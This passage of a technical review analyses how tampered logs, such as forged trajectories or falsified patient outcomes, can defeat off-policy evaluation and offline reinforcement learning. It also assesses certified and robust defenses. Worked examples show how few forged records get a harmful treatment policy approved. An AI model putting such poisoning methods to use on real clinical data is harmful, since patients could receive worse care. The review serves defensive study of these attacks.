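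The safety test still won't approve many new policies. In the grid-world, a new policy would need a capped estimate of about 0.89 for its lower bound, L, to exceed the current policy's 0.797. The experiments compared L with 0.797, but the definition of security requires a threshold higher by α, which raises the required estimate to 0.99 out of a possible 1.

### What the cap does to a weighted estimate

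For WIS the cost seems to be total. Write A for the small difference between the two square roots. The cap is then

$$c=\frac{\rho_{\min}}{k}\cdot\frac{\alpha-A}{1-\alpha+A}$$

For any α up to 0.5, the second fraction is below 1, so c is lower than the smallest possible weight. Panacea therefore reduces every weight to the same number, whether the trajectory is real or forged. With equal weights, the estimate is the plain average of the logged returns, which reflects only the current policy and not the new one.

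The paper doesn't mention this, but its results are consistent with it. If the test averages the logged returns, about 62 forgeries with a return of 1 should push it over the threshold in the diabetes simulator, and about 250 in the grid-world. The paper reports that 65 were enough in the diabetes simulator and that up to about 150 were not enough in the grid-world. The gap between 62 and 65 is within the error of the true values, which are averages of simulated runs. Weighting every return equally would also explain why α = 0.5 and α = 0.01 both gave 65.

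At these settings, Panacea rejects the bad policy because it rejects almost every policy. An excellent new policy would get the same estimate as a terrible one, about 0.03 below the threshold after the margin. The promised limit on the effect of forged data also appears to fail. A user who sets α = 0.01 asks that forgeries raise the average by no more than 0.01, but with equal weights, 65 forgeries in 1,565 trajectories can raise it by up to 0.042. The proof behind the cap takes ρ_min as the smallest real weight without accounting for the fact that the cap can push real weights below it.

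Capping is still reasonable. An analyst could fix a moderate cap in advance, such as 20, and accept some bias, but such a cap would not come with Panacea's guarantee for WIS.

All the reviewers supported acceptance, though two thought the topic was narrow. One reviewer suspected that Seldonian methods without a safety test would be just as vulnerable to tampering, and the 2020 paper does not show otherwise. The final review summary included a request for a reminder that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical safety requirements, and the published version has one.

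### Why did weighted importance sampling look robust two years later?

One forged trajectory defeated weighted importance sampling (WIS) in both 2020 tasks. In the 2022 study, altering about 5 per cent of the records changed the weighted estimate by less than 1 per cent in four of five tasks. The results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different things.

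| | Ozisik and Thomas | Lobo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | adds whole trajectories with any return | alters recorded states, leaves rewards alone |
| Behaviour policy | known | estimated from the altered log |
| Largest weight under the true behaviour policy | around 10³⁰ in the grid-world | about 2 in cancer, 49 in HIV, 162 in Mountain Car |
| What counts as damage | a worse policy passes the test | percentage change in the estimate |

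The weights in the third row are calculated from the papers' settings and plots. Neither paper lists them.

The most important difference is probably that Ozisik and Thomas's attacker can give one trajectory an unusual return as well as a huge weight, while Lobo and colleagues' attacker can only shift weight between the returns already in the log.

The gap between the behaviour policy and the new policy also varied between tasks. In the 2022 HIV task, the behaviour policy took the new policy's action 92.5 per cent of the time. A trajectory that follows the new policy for all 50 steps therefore has a true weight of only 49, against a total of about 1,000 for the real data. One such forged trajectory added to the log would have received less than 5 per cent of the total weight. The share would have been 0.4 per cent in the cancer task and about 39 per cent in Mountain Car. WIS may therefore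 have appeared strong in 2022 largely because some tasks did not allow any one trajectory to dominate, as long as the behaviour policy was estimated well.

Whether the behaviour policy was known can't explain the stability. Estimating the policy from altered records gives the attacker an extra way to distort the weights, which should have made WIS look worse in 2022. However, estimation slightly weakens an attack that uses forged trajectories, because adding many copies of a rare action makes the action look more common and so lowers the weight of the copies.

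The choice of measure widens the gap between the studies further. In the grid-world, an attack could raise the weighted estimate from 0.728 to at most 1, a change of 37 per cent. That would look modest beside the errors of several hundred per cent for other methods in the 2022 results. Yet a change of about 14 per cent is enough to get the worse policy approved, because the two policies are close in value and the margin is only 0.03. Ozisik and Thomas make a similar point when they warn against concluding that ordinary importance sampling is the less sensitive method. Before the attack, the weighted estimate was close to the truth, and so close to the threshold that a small increase was enough to cross it.

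Neither study tested the other's attack. Someone could settle much of the question by adding fabricated trajectories to the 2022 datasets and counting how often a worse policy passes.

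## What if the same altered data both train the policy and judge it?

In the 2020 and 2022 experiments, the researchers chose the new policy before anyone tampered with the data. In practice, a team often learns the policy from a log and then estimates its value from records in the same log. The usual precaution is to learn the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on the rest, called the held-out part. Lee and colleagues did this with the diuretics rule, which they tested on stays from a later year.

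Testing a policy on a held-out part of the log protects against chance results. If a few patients in the training part happened to recover after a useless treatment, the patients in the held-out part probably won't show the same pattern. But tampering that runs through the whole log will be present in both parts, so holding out data doesn't protect against it.

### A harmful drug that passes the check

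Suppose a log covers 1,000 hospital stays with one decision each, whether to give a drug, and clinicians gave it to a random half of the patients. In truth, 60 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 80 per cent survive without it. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. An attacker edits the outcomes of 150 of the 200 patients who died after taking the drug, so that the log shows them as survivors. The analyst then splits the log at random into two halves. Apart from small chance differences, they look like this:

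| | True survival | Training half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60% | 225 of 250 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| No drug | 80% | 200 of 250 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |

Any sensible learning method applied to the training half will produce a policy of giving everyone the drug. On the held-out half, weighted importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the new policy's estimated value is 450/500 = 0.90. Current practice appears to have a value of 425/500 = 0.85. The standard error of the new policy's estimate is about 0.019, so its 95 per cent lower bound is about 0.87, still above current practice. The hospital adopts the policy, and survival falls from 70 to 60 per cent.

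The analyst made no mistake here. The weights are right, coverage is good, and the two halves agree. Ten times as many records with the same share of false outcomes would raise the lower bound to 0.89 and make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why the two halves agree

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if an attacker sets the rewards by a fixed rule, the altered log is equivalent to an honest log from a different environment. They didn't test a held-out evaluation, but the consequence for one is clear. Both parts of the log are fair samples of the false environment, so a sound OPE method will converge on the policy's value there. With R for the true reward and R̂ for the false one, the remaining error is

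$$V_{\hat R}(\pi)-V_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\hat R(s_t,a_t)-R(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

A less biased or less variable estimator will not remove this error, because even an accurate estimate gives the policy's value in the environment the altered data describe, rather than the real one.

Learning from the same data also tends to make the error larger, because a learning algorithm favors actions with high recorded rewards, and these are often the actions whose rewards the attacker inflated most. In the example, the false outcomes add 0.30 to the apparent value of the drug and nothing to that of the alternative. The estimated value of current practice, which uses the drug half the time, is therefore 0.15 too high, while the estimate for the learned policy, which always uses it, is 0.30 too high.

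Splitting the data does help if the attacker altered very few records. A single forged trajectory can be in only one part. If it is in the training part, it may spoil the policy, but the unaltered held-out records can reveal that. If it is in the held-out part, it may spoil the estimate, but it did not affect the policy. With more altered records, a random split into halves is much less likely to put them all in the same part. The chance falls from 50 per cent for two records to about 0.2 per cent for ten.

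Splitting the data by date can also help if the tampering stopped before the later period began, but tampering may go on for years. The allegations against Kaiser's affiliates covered 2009 to 2018. If they are true, a split anywhere within those years could have left false diagnoses on both sides.

### Attacks on the learning step

Several teams have attacked only the learning step. In the three attacks described here, the researchers ran the learned policy in a simulator, so the results show its true performance. None of the teams reported an offline estimate of that performance from the altered data.

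Xu and colleagues changed only rewards, and their attacker didn't know which learning algorithm the victim would use. The attacker first reverses the sign of every reward and trains a bad policy on the altered data. This policy should be close to the worst that the data support. The attacker then trains five good policies on the log. Finally, the attacker raises the rewards of logged actions that resemble the bad policy's choices and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the good policies' choices. The total change was no larger than reversing the signs of a random 30 per cent of the rewards would require.

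The experiments covered six combinations of a simulated-robot dataset and a learning algorithm. The new attack reduced the total score from 488 to 331, a drop of 32 per cent, while reversing random signs reduced it by 15 per cent. But in one combination, random reversals did slightly more damage than the new attack, and in another, an older attack reduced the score from 44 to 2 while the new one reduced it only to 38.

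They also reversed every reward in each dataset. In one combination the learned policy still scored 68, compared with 82 on the honest data. That dataset came from a single, moderately good policy, and the learning algorithm avoids actions that the data don't support, so the learned policy had to stay close to the original one. An offline estimate has no such protection, because reversing every reward changes the sign of any policy's estimated value. A learning algorithm could therefore produce a decent policy despite the tampering, and the evaluation could still reject it.

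The attack by Zhou and colleagues leaves rewards unchanged but removes coverage of rare action sequences. They measure coverage by the largest importance weight, where a logged sequence's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The largest weight can grow exponentially with sequence length.

To find the rare sequences, the attacker sorts similar pairs of states and actions into a few groups (eight worked best in one task). The attacker then converts each stretch of five steps into a string of group labels, removes consecutive repeats, and counts how often each string occurs. Next, the attacker slightly alters the states and actions in the rarest stretches until they count as common ones. Changing 1 per cent of the data reduced the average reward by 83 per cent across four learning algorithms and four tasks, three with simulated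 robots and one in a driving simulator. When the attacker formed the groups from features learned by a neural network, the reduction was 90 per cent. These averages come from 50 runs in the test environment. Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper limit on errors in value, but did not measure these errors.

The 5 per cent perturbation limit is looser than it sounds, because it is a percentage of the largest number in the state. If that number is 10, a joint angle of 0.1 may change by 0.5, five times its own size. Even so, the results are surprising. In one walking task, altering 1 per cent of the data reduced the reward of behaviour cloning, which just imitates the logged actions, by 86 per cent. Somebody should repeat this experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

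Qiu and colleagues give the largest changes to the records with the largest Bellman residuals. Write e_i for the residual of record i, c_i for the size of the change to it, and B for the total budget. The attacker solves

$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_N}\ \sum_i |e_i|\,c_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c_i^2\le B$$

Setting the derivative |e_i| − 2λc_i to zero gives c_i = |e_i|/(2λ), so each change is proportional to the size of the record's residual. The constant λ is set so that the changes use the whole budget. For residuals of 8, 4 and 1 and a budget of 0.81, the best changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which give a maximum sum of 8.1. Three equal changes of 0.52 would use the same budget and give about 6.8.

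In the most damaging of seven settings, the true return of a simulated walking robot fell by 82 to 85 per cent with three learning algorithms and by 33 per cent with a fourth. In the least damaging, it fell by 14 to 28 per cent. Qiu and colleagues claim that in all configurations their method beat an earlier one that gives every targeted record the same limit. Their results include an exception, and they show results for only one of the three robots they mention.

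It would take fairly little work to find out what an evaluator would have seen in these experiments. Someone could hold out part of each altered dataset, use it to estimate the learned policy's value, and compare the estimate with the simulator's result. False rewards like those in the drug example would probably make the bad policy look good. For altered states and actions, it's hard to predict even the direction of the error.

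### Voting among separately trained policies

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on the damage tampering can do. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that an output changes by no more than a stated amount if the attacker alters at most a stated number of records.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) bases its certificate on voting. It divides the trajectories into, say, 50 parts and trains a separate policy on each. A trajectory's own content determines its part, so altering one trajectory cannot move any other to a different part. For video games, the method adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divides by the number of parts, and uses the remainder to assign the part. In each state, the 50 policies vote, and the action with the most votes is chosen.

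Adding or removing one trajectory can affect only one of the 50 policies, so K such changes can affect at most K policies. Each affected policy may switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The winning action therefore still wins if its original lead is greater than 2K. Suppose 34 policies vote to brake and 16 to continue. If an attacker switches 8 votes, braking still wins by 26 to 24, but switching 9 produces a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part of the data and may add the forgery to another.

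A held-out evaluation also divides the log, but it works only if the held-out part has not been altered. Voting among the policies can work even when several parts contain false records, as long as most of them still agree.

The certificate for a single action doesn't guarantee a good total reward. To find what total is guaranteed, Wu and colleagues work out which actions could win each vote after K changes, follow every course the game could then take, and take the lowest total. This requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, whereas patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment. The number of possible courses also grows so quickly that the researchers stopped after 400 steps in Freeway, a road-crossing game, and after 75 in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game.

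### Limiting what one record can do

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these restrictions with differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from sensitive data. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

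$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection. If both are close to zero, the output is about equally likely with or without a particular patient's record, so nobody can learn much about that patient from it. The same limit on how much the probabilities can change applies if someone falsifies the record, so it also protects against tampering.

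The simplest case, with δ = 0, shows how this leads to a certificate. For r altered records, applying the inequality r times gives a factor of e^{rε}. Let M be the whole training procedure and let J be the average return of the policies it produces, with returns between 0 and b. An average of this kind equals the area under the curve of probabilities of exceeding each level t:

$$J=\int_0^b \Pr[\text{return}>t]\,dt$$

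Tampering with r records can shrink each of these probabilities by at most the factor e^{−rε}, so it can shrink their total by no more than that:

$$J_{\text{altered}}\ge e^{-r\varepsilon}\,J_{\text{clean}}$$

If ε is 0.01, an attacker who alters 69 records can reduce the average return by at most about half, since e^{−0.69} is about 0.50.

To train a policy this way, Liu and colleagues limit how far any one trajectory can move the policy's parameters at each training step, and add random noise. They train 50 policies, play 500 games with them, and calculate a lower bound on the average return with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then reduce this bound to allow for tampering. Their best results come from a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter limit when training takes many small steps. The method also works when the environment is random or the actions are continuous.

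### The conditions behind the 7 per cent

Liu and colleagues report that performance falls by no more than 50 per cent with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent in earlier work (COPA). Both of these headline percentages are for Freeway, where Liu and colleagues' exact figure is 7.17 per cent of whole trajectories, or about 70 of 976. In Breakout, their figure was 2.05 per cent, or about 75 of 3,648 trajectories, compared with 0.0075 per cent for COPA.

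The percentages can't have the same denominator, because 0.008 per cent of a dataset of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The apparent improvement of about 900 times in Freeway therefore can't be taken at face value. The methods also differ in what they certify, since COPA covers the reward in one particular shortened game and the newer method covers the average over full games.

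It is fairer to compare how many altered trajectories each method tolerates when certifying single actions, which both methods can do. With the same learning algorithm and similar performance, the newer method tolerated an average of 58.7 altered trajectories in Freeway, against 10.1 for voting, a roughly sixfold improvement. In Breakout the averages were 7.6 and 6.6, an improvement of about 15 per cent.

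The added noise also makes the policy worse even without an attack. In Freeway, the average score with one learning algorithm fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, depending on the amount of noise. The guaranteed 50 per cent is a share of this lower score, so the guaranteed minimum is about 8, or 40 per cent of the score without noise. In Breakout, the strongest noise reduced another algorithm's score from 389 to 103.

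The certificate did better for a simulated running robot. With 10 per cent of the trajectories altered, it guaranteed a return of at least 48.8, compared with 87.0 without an attack. When Liu and colleagues reversed the rewards in that many trajectories, the robot's average return was 68.5. That attack was simple, and a cleverer one might push the return closer to the guaranteed minimum.

An attacker who spreads small changes across the log could easily exceed these limits. Lobo and colleagues altered about 5 per cent of the recorded steps. In the Freeway dataset, that would be 100,000 of the 2 million steps, enough to affect every trajectory. Liu and colleagues have a separate certificate for altered steps, but its limit is only about ten times the limit on altered trajectories. In Freeway, this would be roughly 700 steps, or 0.035 per cent of the data.

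### Does either certificate cover the estimated value?

Neither certificate covers a value estimated from altered data. Wu and colleagues aim to certify how the trained policy performs "in a clean environment", and Liu and colleagues measure performance by having the policy play the game. To get the same measurement, a hospital would have to run the policy on patients, which is what it uses OPE to avoid.

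Using an offline estimate in the formula instead would not work. Suppose an altered log gives an estimate of 0.90 for a policy whose true value is 0.20. Allowing for a 50 per cent fall would give a guaranteed minimum of 0.45, more than twice the true value. The certificate limits how much tampering can change the trained policy, but the same false records can change the estimate of that policy's value by far more.

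Ozisik and Thomas's cap on importance weights protects a safety test that uses ordinary importance sampling, but only for a policy fixed in advance. An attacker who has seen the whole log and can also tamper with the training part could steer the learning towards a policy that happens to look good on the honest held-out records. The test's 5 per cent risk of error assumes that nobody used those records to choose the policy.

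Differential privacy could in principle protect the estimated value too, because its definition applies to any randomised output. Liu and colleagues cite a differentially private method for policy evaluation from 2016, but their certificate doesn't use it. A hospital would need protection for both the policy and its estimated value, and the same altered records could count against both limits.

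## Can an estimator be built that tolerates altered data?

A well-designed estimator can limit the harm from altered records, but it cannot recover evidence that an attacker has overwritten. If the new policy relies on actions that are rare in the log, an attacker can overwrite most of the relevant evidence by changing very few records.

### What counts as corruption

Researchers use "robust" to describe methods that deal with different problems. With heavy-tailed noise, every record is true but a few rewards are extreme, such as one enormous bill among thousands of ordinary ones. With random corruption, some records are false, but nobody chose which ones or what they contain. With adversarial corruption, somebody chose the false values to mislead. A method that copes well with heavy-tailed noise can still fail against an attacker, who can look at the method before choosing the records.

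Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a contamination model for the adversarial case. The log starts as N true records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker inspects them all and may replace a limited number with anything at all. With c for the corrupted share and a tilde for the true records, the limit is

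$$\#\{i:(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)\neq(\tilde s_i,\tilde a_i,\tilde r_i,\tilde s'_i)\}\le cN$$

There is no perturbation limit, and the analyst sees only the altered log.

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, use a milder model, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber. A biased coin decides, record by record, whether the reward is true or false:

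$$r\sim(1-c)\,\mathcal D(s)+c\,\mathcal Q$$

Here 𝒟(s) is the true distribution of rewards in state s, and 𝒬 is any distribution the attacker chooses. The attacker still controls the false rewards but not which records receive them, and this restriction is very important for off-policy evaluation.

### A treatment in 2 per cent of the log

Suppose a log records one decision for each of 10,000 patients, and clinicians treated 200 of them, or 2 per cent. The new policy would treat 60 per cent. The reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, and 70 per cent of untreated patients recover. If a share m of treated patients recover, the new policy's value is 0.6m + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.6m + 0.28.

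An attacker who can rewrite 2 per cent of the records can rewrite those of all 200 treated patients, and so controls all the evidence on 60 per cent of the new policy's decisions. If no treated patient recovers, the true value is 0.28, but the attacker can record all 200 as recoveries. The log then looks exactly like an unaltered log from a case where the treatment always works and the value is 0.88. An estimator must return the same number in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.30 in one of them.

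Altering 1 per cent of the data is enough. If the treatment always works, the attacker can turn 100 of the recoveries into failures, and if it never works, 100 of the failures into recoveries. Either way, the analyst sees 100 recoveries and 100 failures.

The same argument covers smaller amounts of tampering. Let p be the treatment's share of the log and q its share under the new policy. As long as c is no more than half of p, and apart from chance differences between the logs, some world exists in which the error is at least

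$$c\cdot\frac{q}{p}$$

The ratio q/p is the importance weight of a treated patient, here 0.60/0.02 = 30. A corrupted share of 0.1 per cent causes an unavoidable error of 0.03, and 0.5 per cent causes one of 0.15. Even a log of ten million decisions would not reduce these errors if the shares stayed the same. A new policy that treated fewer patients would reduce them. If it treated 4 per cent of patients, the ratio would be 2, and a corrupted share of 1 per cent would cause an unavoidable error of only 0.02.

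The same share of corrupted records does much less damage under the coin-toss model. With c at 2 per cent, the coin would pick about 4 of the 200 treated patients. False outcomes for those 4 could shift the treatment's recovery rate by 0.02 and the policy value by about 0.012. A guarantee stated for "2 per cent corruption" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the corrupted records are chosen.

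In this example, another estimator could improve little on ordinary importance sampling. When the action probabilities are known and rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one record moves the sum in ordinary importance sampling by at most 30. Altering a fraction c of the records therefore moves the estimate by at most 30c, which equals the unavoidable error.

Long trajectories leave more room for improvement. The forged ten-step trajectory described earlier, with a weight of 1,024, raised the ordinary estimate by about 1.02. But the new policy would produce that sequence of actions in only about 11 per cent of stays (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so the sequence's outcome can change the true value by at most 0.11. An estimator that took this limit into account could avoid most of the error.

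### Lower bounds for learned policies

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar limit for learning a policy. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in d known features. The true records are independent, and the expected reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. For episodes of H steps, any learning algorithm can end up with a policy whose value falls short of the best by an amount of the order

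$$d\,H\,c$$

In the simplest case, each pair of state and action has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs. The diuretics rule had 60 states and two actions, which makes 120 pairs. At least one pair accounts for no more than 1/120 of the records. An attacker who can corrupt 0.1 per cent of all records can use them all on that pair, altering about 12 per cent of its records and raising its average recorded reward by 0.12. Suppose another action's true reward is 0.06 higher than the rare pair's. After the attack, the rare pair appears better by 0.06, and the learner has no way to distinguish this from a real advantage.

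Collecting the data more evenly cannot prevent this, because some pair is always the rarest. The attacker only needs to alter rewards and can do so knowing how often each pair occurs, without seeing the records. In ordinary robust statistics, the best estimators of a mean have errors that do not grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the log being a mixture of many separate estimation problems, which lets the attacker concentrate on one of them.

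In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure corruption by the size of the changes rather than the number of altered records. They calculate how far the corruption shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state at each step, then add these shifts over n trajectories to get a total, ζ. A thousand tiny changes can therefore count as much as one large one. The attacker in their model also acts while the data are being collected, so a false reading can affect everything the clinician does afterwards.

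For linear problems, corruption contributes an error of order dζ/n to Ye and colleagues' algorithm, where d is the number of features, ζ is the total corruption and n is the number of trajectories. They prove that no algorithm can do better, even when given ζ. The result assumes that the logged data cover every direction of the feature space reasonably well and that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1. Ignoring constants, 10 features, 1,000 trajectories and a total corruption of 20 would give an error of 0.2 on that reward scale.

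Both lower bounds concern the quality of a learned policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the growth with d also applies to off-policy evaluation. The treatment example suggests that this depends on the policy being evaluated. If d actions are equally common in the log and the new policy always takes the same one, q/p equals d for that action, and the unavoidable error is d times the corrupted share. If the new policy resembles current practice, the ratio stays near 1 however many actions there are. An evaluator needs accurate evidence only on the actions the new policy would take, whereas a learner has to compare every action, including the rarest.

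### Why the corrupted share has to be known

Zhang and colleagues also built an algorithm that works backwards from the last step, fitting a value function at each step with a form of regression that resists false records. If the log covers every direction of the feature space, the algorithm can run without being given the corrupted share of the data, provided that the regression routine can too. Part of the error remains even with unlimited data.

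Without full coverage, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions, and the size of the penalty depends on the corrupted share. The error grows with the square root of c times a coverage ratio. When states and actions are discrete, that ratio is the largest q/p for the policy the learner is meant to match.

They then proved that no algorithm could do without this knowledge. Suppose a log contains two actions. The first appears in 2 per cent of records, always with a recovery, and the second appears in the other 98 per cent, with a recovery half the time. If the log is unaltered, the first action is better by 0.5. If an attacker has altered 2 per cent of the records, the first action may never work, in which case it is worse by 0.5. An algorithm that finds the best policy on every unaltered log, given enough data, has to choose the first action here, so it fails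 badly in the altered case, even though the log contains plenty of good evidence about the second action, which is the right choice.

The same argument applies to estimating a value. In the treatment example, any estimator that converges to the truth on every unaltered log must return 0.88 when all 200 treated patients appear to have recovered. If the attacker invented those recoveries, the error is 0.60, twice that of a hedged estimate. But hedging makes the estimate worse when the log is unaltered, and the right amount depends on how much tampering the analyst thinks possible. Someone who could run the policy would avoid the problem by trying the rare action more often.

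Ye and colleagues' method gives less weight to a record when few others resemble it, because a false record does most harm where no other records contradict it. In theory, the analyst must know the total corruption here too, to set the strength of the weighting. In their experiments, they tuned the strength instead, but a hospital might have only the altered log to tune it on. Their learned policies earned an average return of 2,213 across 12 combinations of simulated robot and attack, compared with 1,084 for the same method without the weighting.

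The same experiments show that tests with random corruption can be misleading. On one simulated robot, the weighted method earned 7,300 when the false rewards were random and 1,017 when they were adversarial, though the two kinds of attack may also have differed in size.

### Splitting the log into blocks

The median of means, an older idea from statistics, protects an average against a few extreme values. The analyst splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. An extreme value can distort only the average of its own block. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to off-policy evaluation in a method called ROAM, which first appeared in 2023.

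ROAM divides the trajectories into K blocks and runs an ordinary direct method on each, which gives K fitted value functions. For every state and action, it takes the median of the K fitted values. It then averages these medians over the starting states and the new policy's actions:

$$\hat V=\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi_e}\Big[\operatorname{median}\big(\hat Q_1(s,a),\dots,\hat Q_K(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

One variant computes a policy value from each block and takes the median. Another uses importance sampling within the blocks, weighting states and actions instead of whole trajectories.

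Suppose 1,000 trajectories are split into 20 blocks of 50. Nine false trajectories can spoil at most nine blocks, leaving at least eleven honest ones. The median of the 20 block estimates is halfway between the tenth and the eleventh, so it stays within the range of the honest estimates. Ten false trajectories in ten different blocks can push the median as far as the attacker likes. If the analyst splits the log at random after the tampering, ten false trajectories will land in ten different blocks only about 7 per cent of the time, and an attacker would need about 14 to spoil ten blocks on average. If the split follows something predictable, such as the patient number, ten are enough.

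To tolerate 50 false trajectories, the analyst would need more than 100 blocks, with about ten trajectories in each. Ten is too few when the new policy relies on a rare action. In the treatment example, a block of ten patients has an 82 per cent chance of containing no treated patient. Suppose 90 per cent of treated patients recover, so the true value is 0.82. With importance sampling in each block, most blocks would miss the treatment's contribution, and the median would be about 0.3 even on an untampered log. With 20 blocks of 50, the median would typically be about 0.88.

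The median can also be far from the true value while staying within the range of the honest blocks' estimates, because estimates from small blocks vary widely. If nine false trajectories push nine of the 20 blocks to very high values, the median falls between the two highest honest estimates. In this example, the median would typically be around 1.5, although no policy value can exceed 1.

Zhu and colleagues designed ROAM for heavy-tailed rewards, and their proofs cover only that case. The proofs assume that records are independent and come from one distribution, though the rewards may have infinite variance. Their theorems set the number of blocks at 8 ln(2/δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 95 per cent confidence, this gives 30 blocks whatever the size of the log. By the counting argument, 30 blocks withstand 14 false trajectories, which is 1.4 per cent of a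 log of 1,000 but only 0.014 per cent of a log of 100,000. An analyst worried about tampering would have to increase the number of blocks with the size of the log, which requires some idea of the corrupted share.

Their experiments add independent, heavy-tailed noise with an average of zero to the rewards in cartpole, the pole-balancing task, using logs of 100 episodes. Across these tests, the ordinary methods' root-mean-square error was 1.5 to 30 times that of the new methods. Averaging the blocks instead of taking the median did not help, and a moderate number of blocks worked best. The experiments do not test an attacker, who would choose false rewards that do not average out. An attacker could also affect every block by altering one step in every trajectory, which the budget in the 2022 HIV experiment would have allowed.

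Zhu and colleagues also suggest taking a low quantile of the block values as a lower confidence bound, which could matter for safety tests. With 20 blocks, an analyst might use the second-lowest value. To control that bound, someone who wants a bad policy approved would have to spoil 19 blocks, while someone who wants a good policy rejected would have to spoil only two. A hospital that fears harmful new policies more than missed improvements might accept that trade-off.

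### An average that discounts large values

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, keep all the data together and change the way of averaging. Their estimator applies to single decisions with positive rewards. With w_i for the importance weight and r_i for the reward, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\Big),\qquad \lambda<0$$

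As λ approaches zero, the estimator becomes ordinary importance sampling. When λ is more negative, the exponential of a very large weighted reward is almost zero, so that record adds little to the sum. This resembles capping the weights, but it is gradual and also depends on the reward.

Adding the earlier forgery, with a weighted reward of 1,024, to 1,000 honest records with a weighted reward of 0.30 each gives an estimate of 0.31 at λ = −0.1, compared with 1.32 for the ordinary average. The formula implies that k forged records added to n honest ones cannot raise the estimate by more than ln(1 + k/n)/|λ|, however large their weights. For 50 forgeries and 1,000 honest records, the limit is 0.49 at λ = −0.1 and 0.05 at λ = −1.

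The formula that protects against altered data also shrinks large weighted rewards that are genuine, which can make the estimate less accurate. In the treatment example, when all 200 treated patients appear to have recovered, ordinary importance sampling gives 0.88 and the log-sum-exponential estimator gives 0.48 at λ = −0.1. If the attacker invented the recoveries, the true value is 0.28, so the log-sum-exponential estimator reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.20. But if the recoveries are real, ordinary importance sampling has no error and the log-sum-exponential estimate is 0.40 too low.

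The restriction to positive rewards matters in practice because some studies use negative ones. The diuretics study, for example, scored a death as −100. Adding a single record with a weighted reward of −1,000 to the same 1,000 honest records would lower the ordinary average to −0.70 and the log-sum-exponential estimate to about −931. An analyst could first add a constant to every reward to make them all positive, but the formula is not linear, so the choice of constant would affect the answer.

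The tests of value estimation in the paper's main text use heavy-tailed data, and the estimator does well on them. In one simulation with 1,000 records and rewards that grow very fast, its mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the closest competitor, another smoothing method, and about 134 for importance sampling with normalised weights. The estimator achieved much lower variance by allowing some bias.

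The paper's results on noisy rewards concern learned policies. Behnamnia and colleagues turned a set of handwritten characters into a log, with a reward of 1 for naming a character correctly, and then switched rewards at random. The learned policy named 88.5 per cent of characters correctly with no switching and 88.7 per cent when the switching probability was 50 per cent. This is only weak evidence that value estimates would tolerate the same noise. If only successes switch, as in the paper's example, every action's expected reward falls by half. A learner can still find the best action because the ranking is unchanged, but an estimate of its value that accurately reflected the altered rewards would also fall by half.

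The theory does not cover worst-case tampering. Behnamnia and colleagues list adversarial perturbation among the sources of noise, but they model all noise as a change in the distribution of rewards for a given patient and action. This model covers an attacker who follows a fixed rule, such as raising the reward of every treated patient. It does not cover one who inspects the finished log and picks which records to alter, or who alters the recorded states, actions or probabilities. The theorem also limits the loss from a learned policy, not the error in an estimated value. Their rule for choosing λ under noise requires the distance between the true and altered reward distributions, which is a measure of how much the rewards were corrupted.

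### Robust temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a direct method that works through the data one step at a time, moving the fitted value of the current state slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Maity and Mitra show that if an attacker controls even a tiny share of the rewards, the ordinary algorithm can converge to any value function the attacker wants. For example, at a discount factor of 0.98, a process with a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 50, and replacing one reward in a thousand with 1,000 raises that to about 100.

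The proposed remedy, Robust-TD, relies on the fact that rewards enter the calculation only through the average product of each feature and the reward. The algorithm estimates these averages with a median of means over all the data so far. Because successive steps of a trajectory resemble each other, it first thins the data, keeping only steps far enough apart to be nearly independent. If the resulting estimates are implausibly large, it replaces them with zero.

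After T steps, and leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, the expected squared error in the fitted coefficients is of the order

$$\frac{\tau}{T}+c$$

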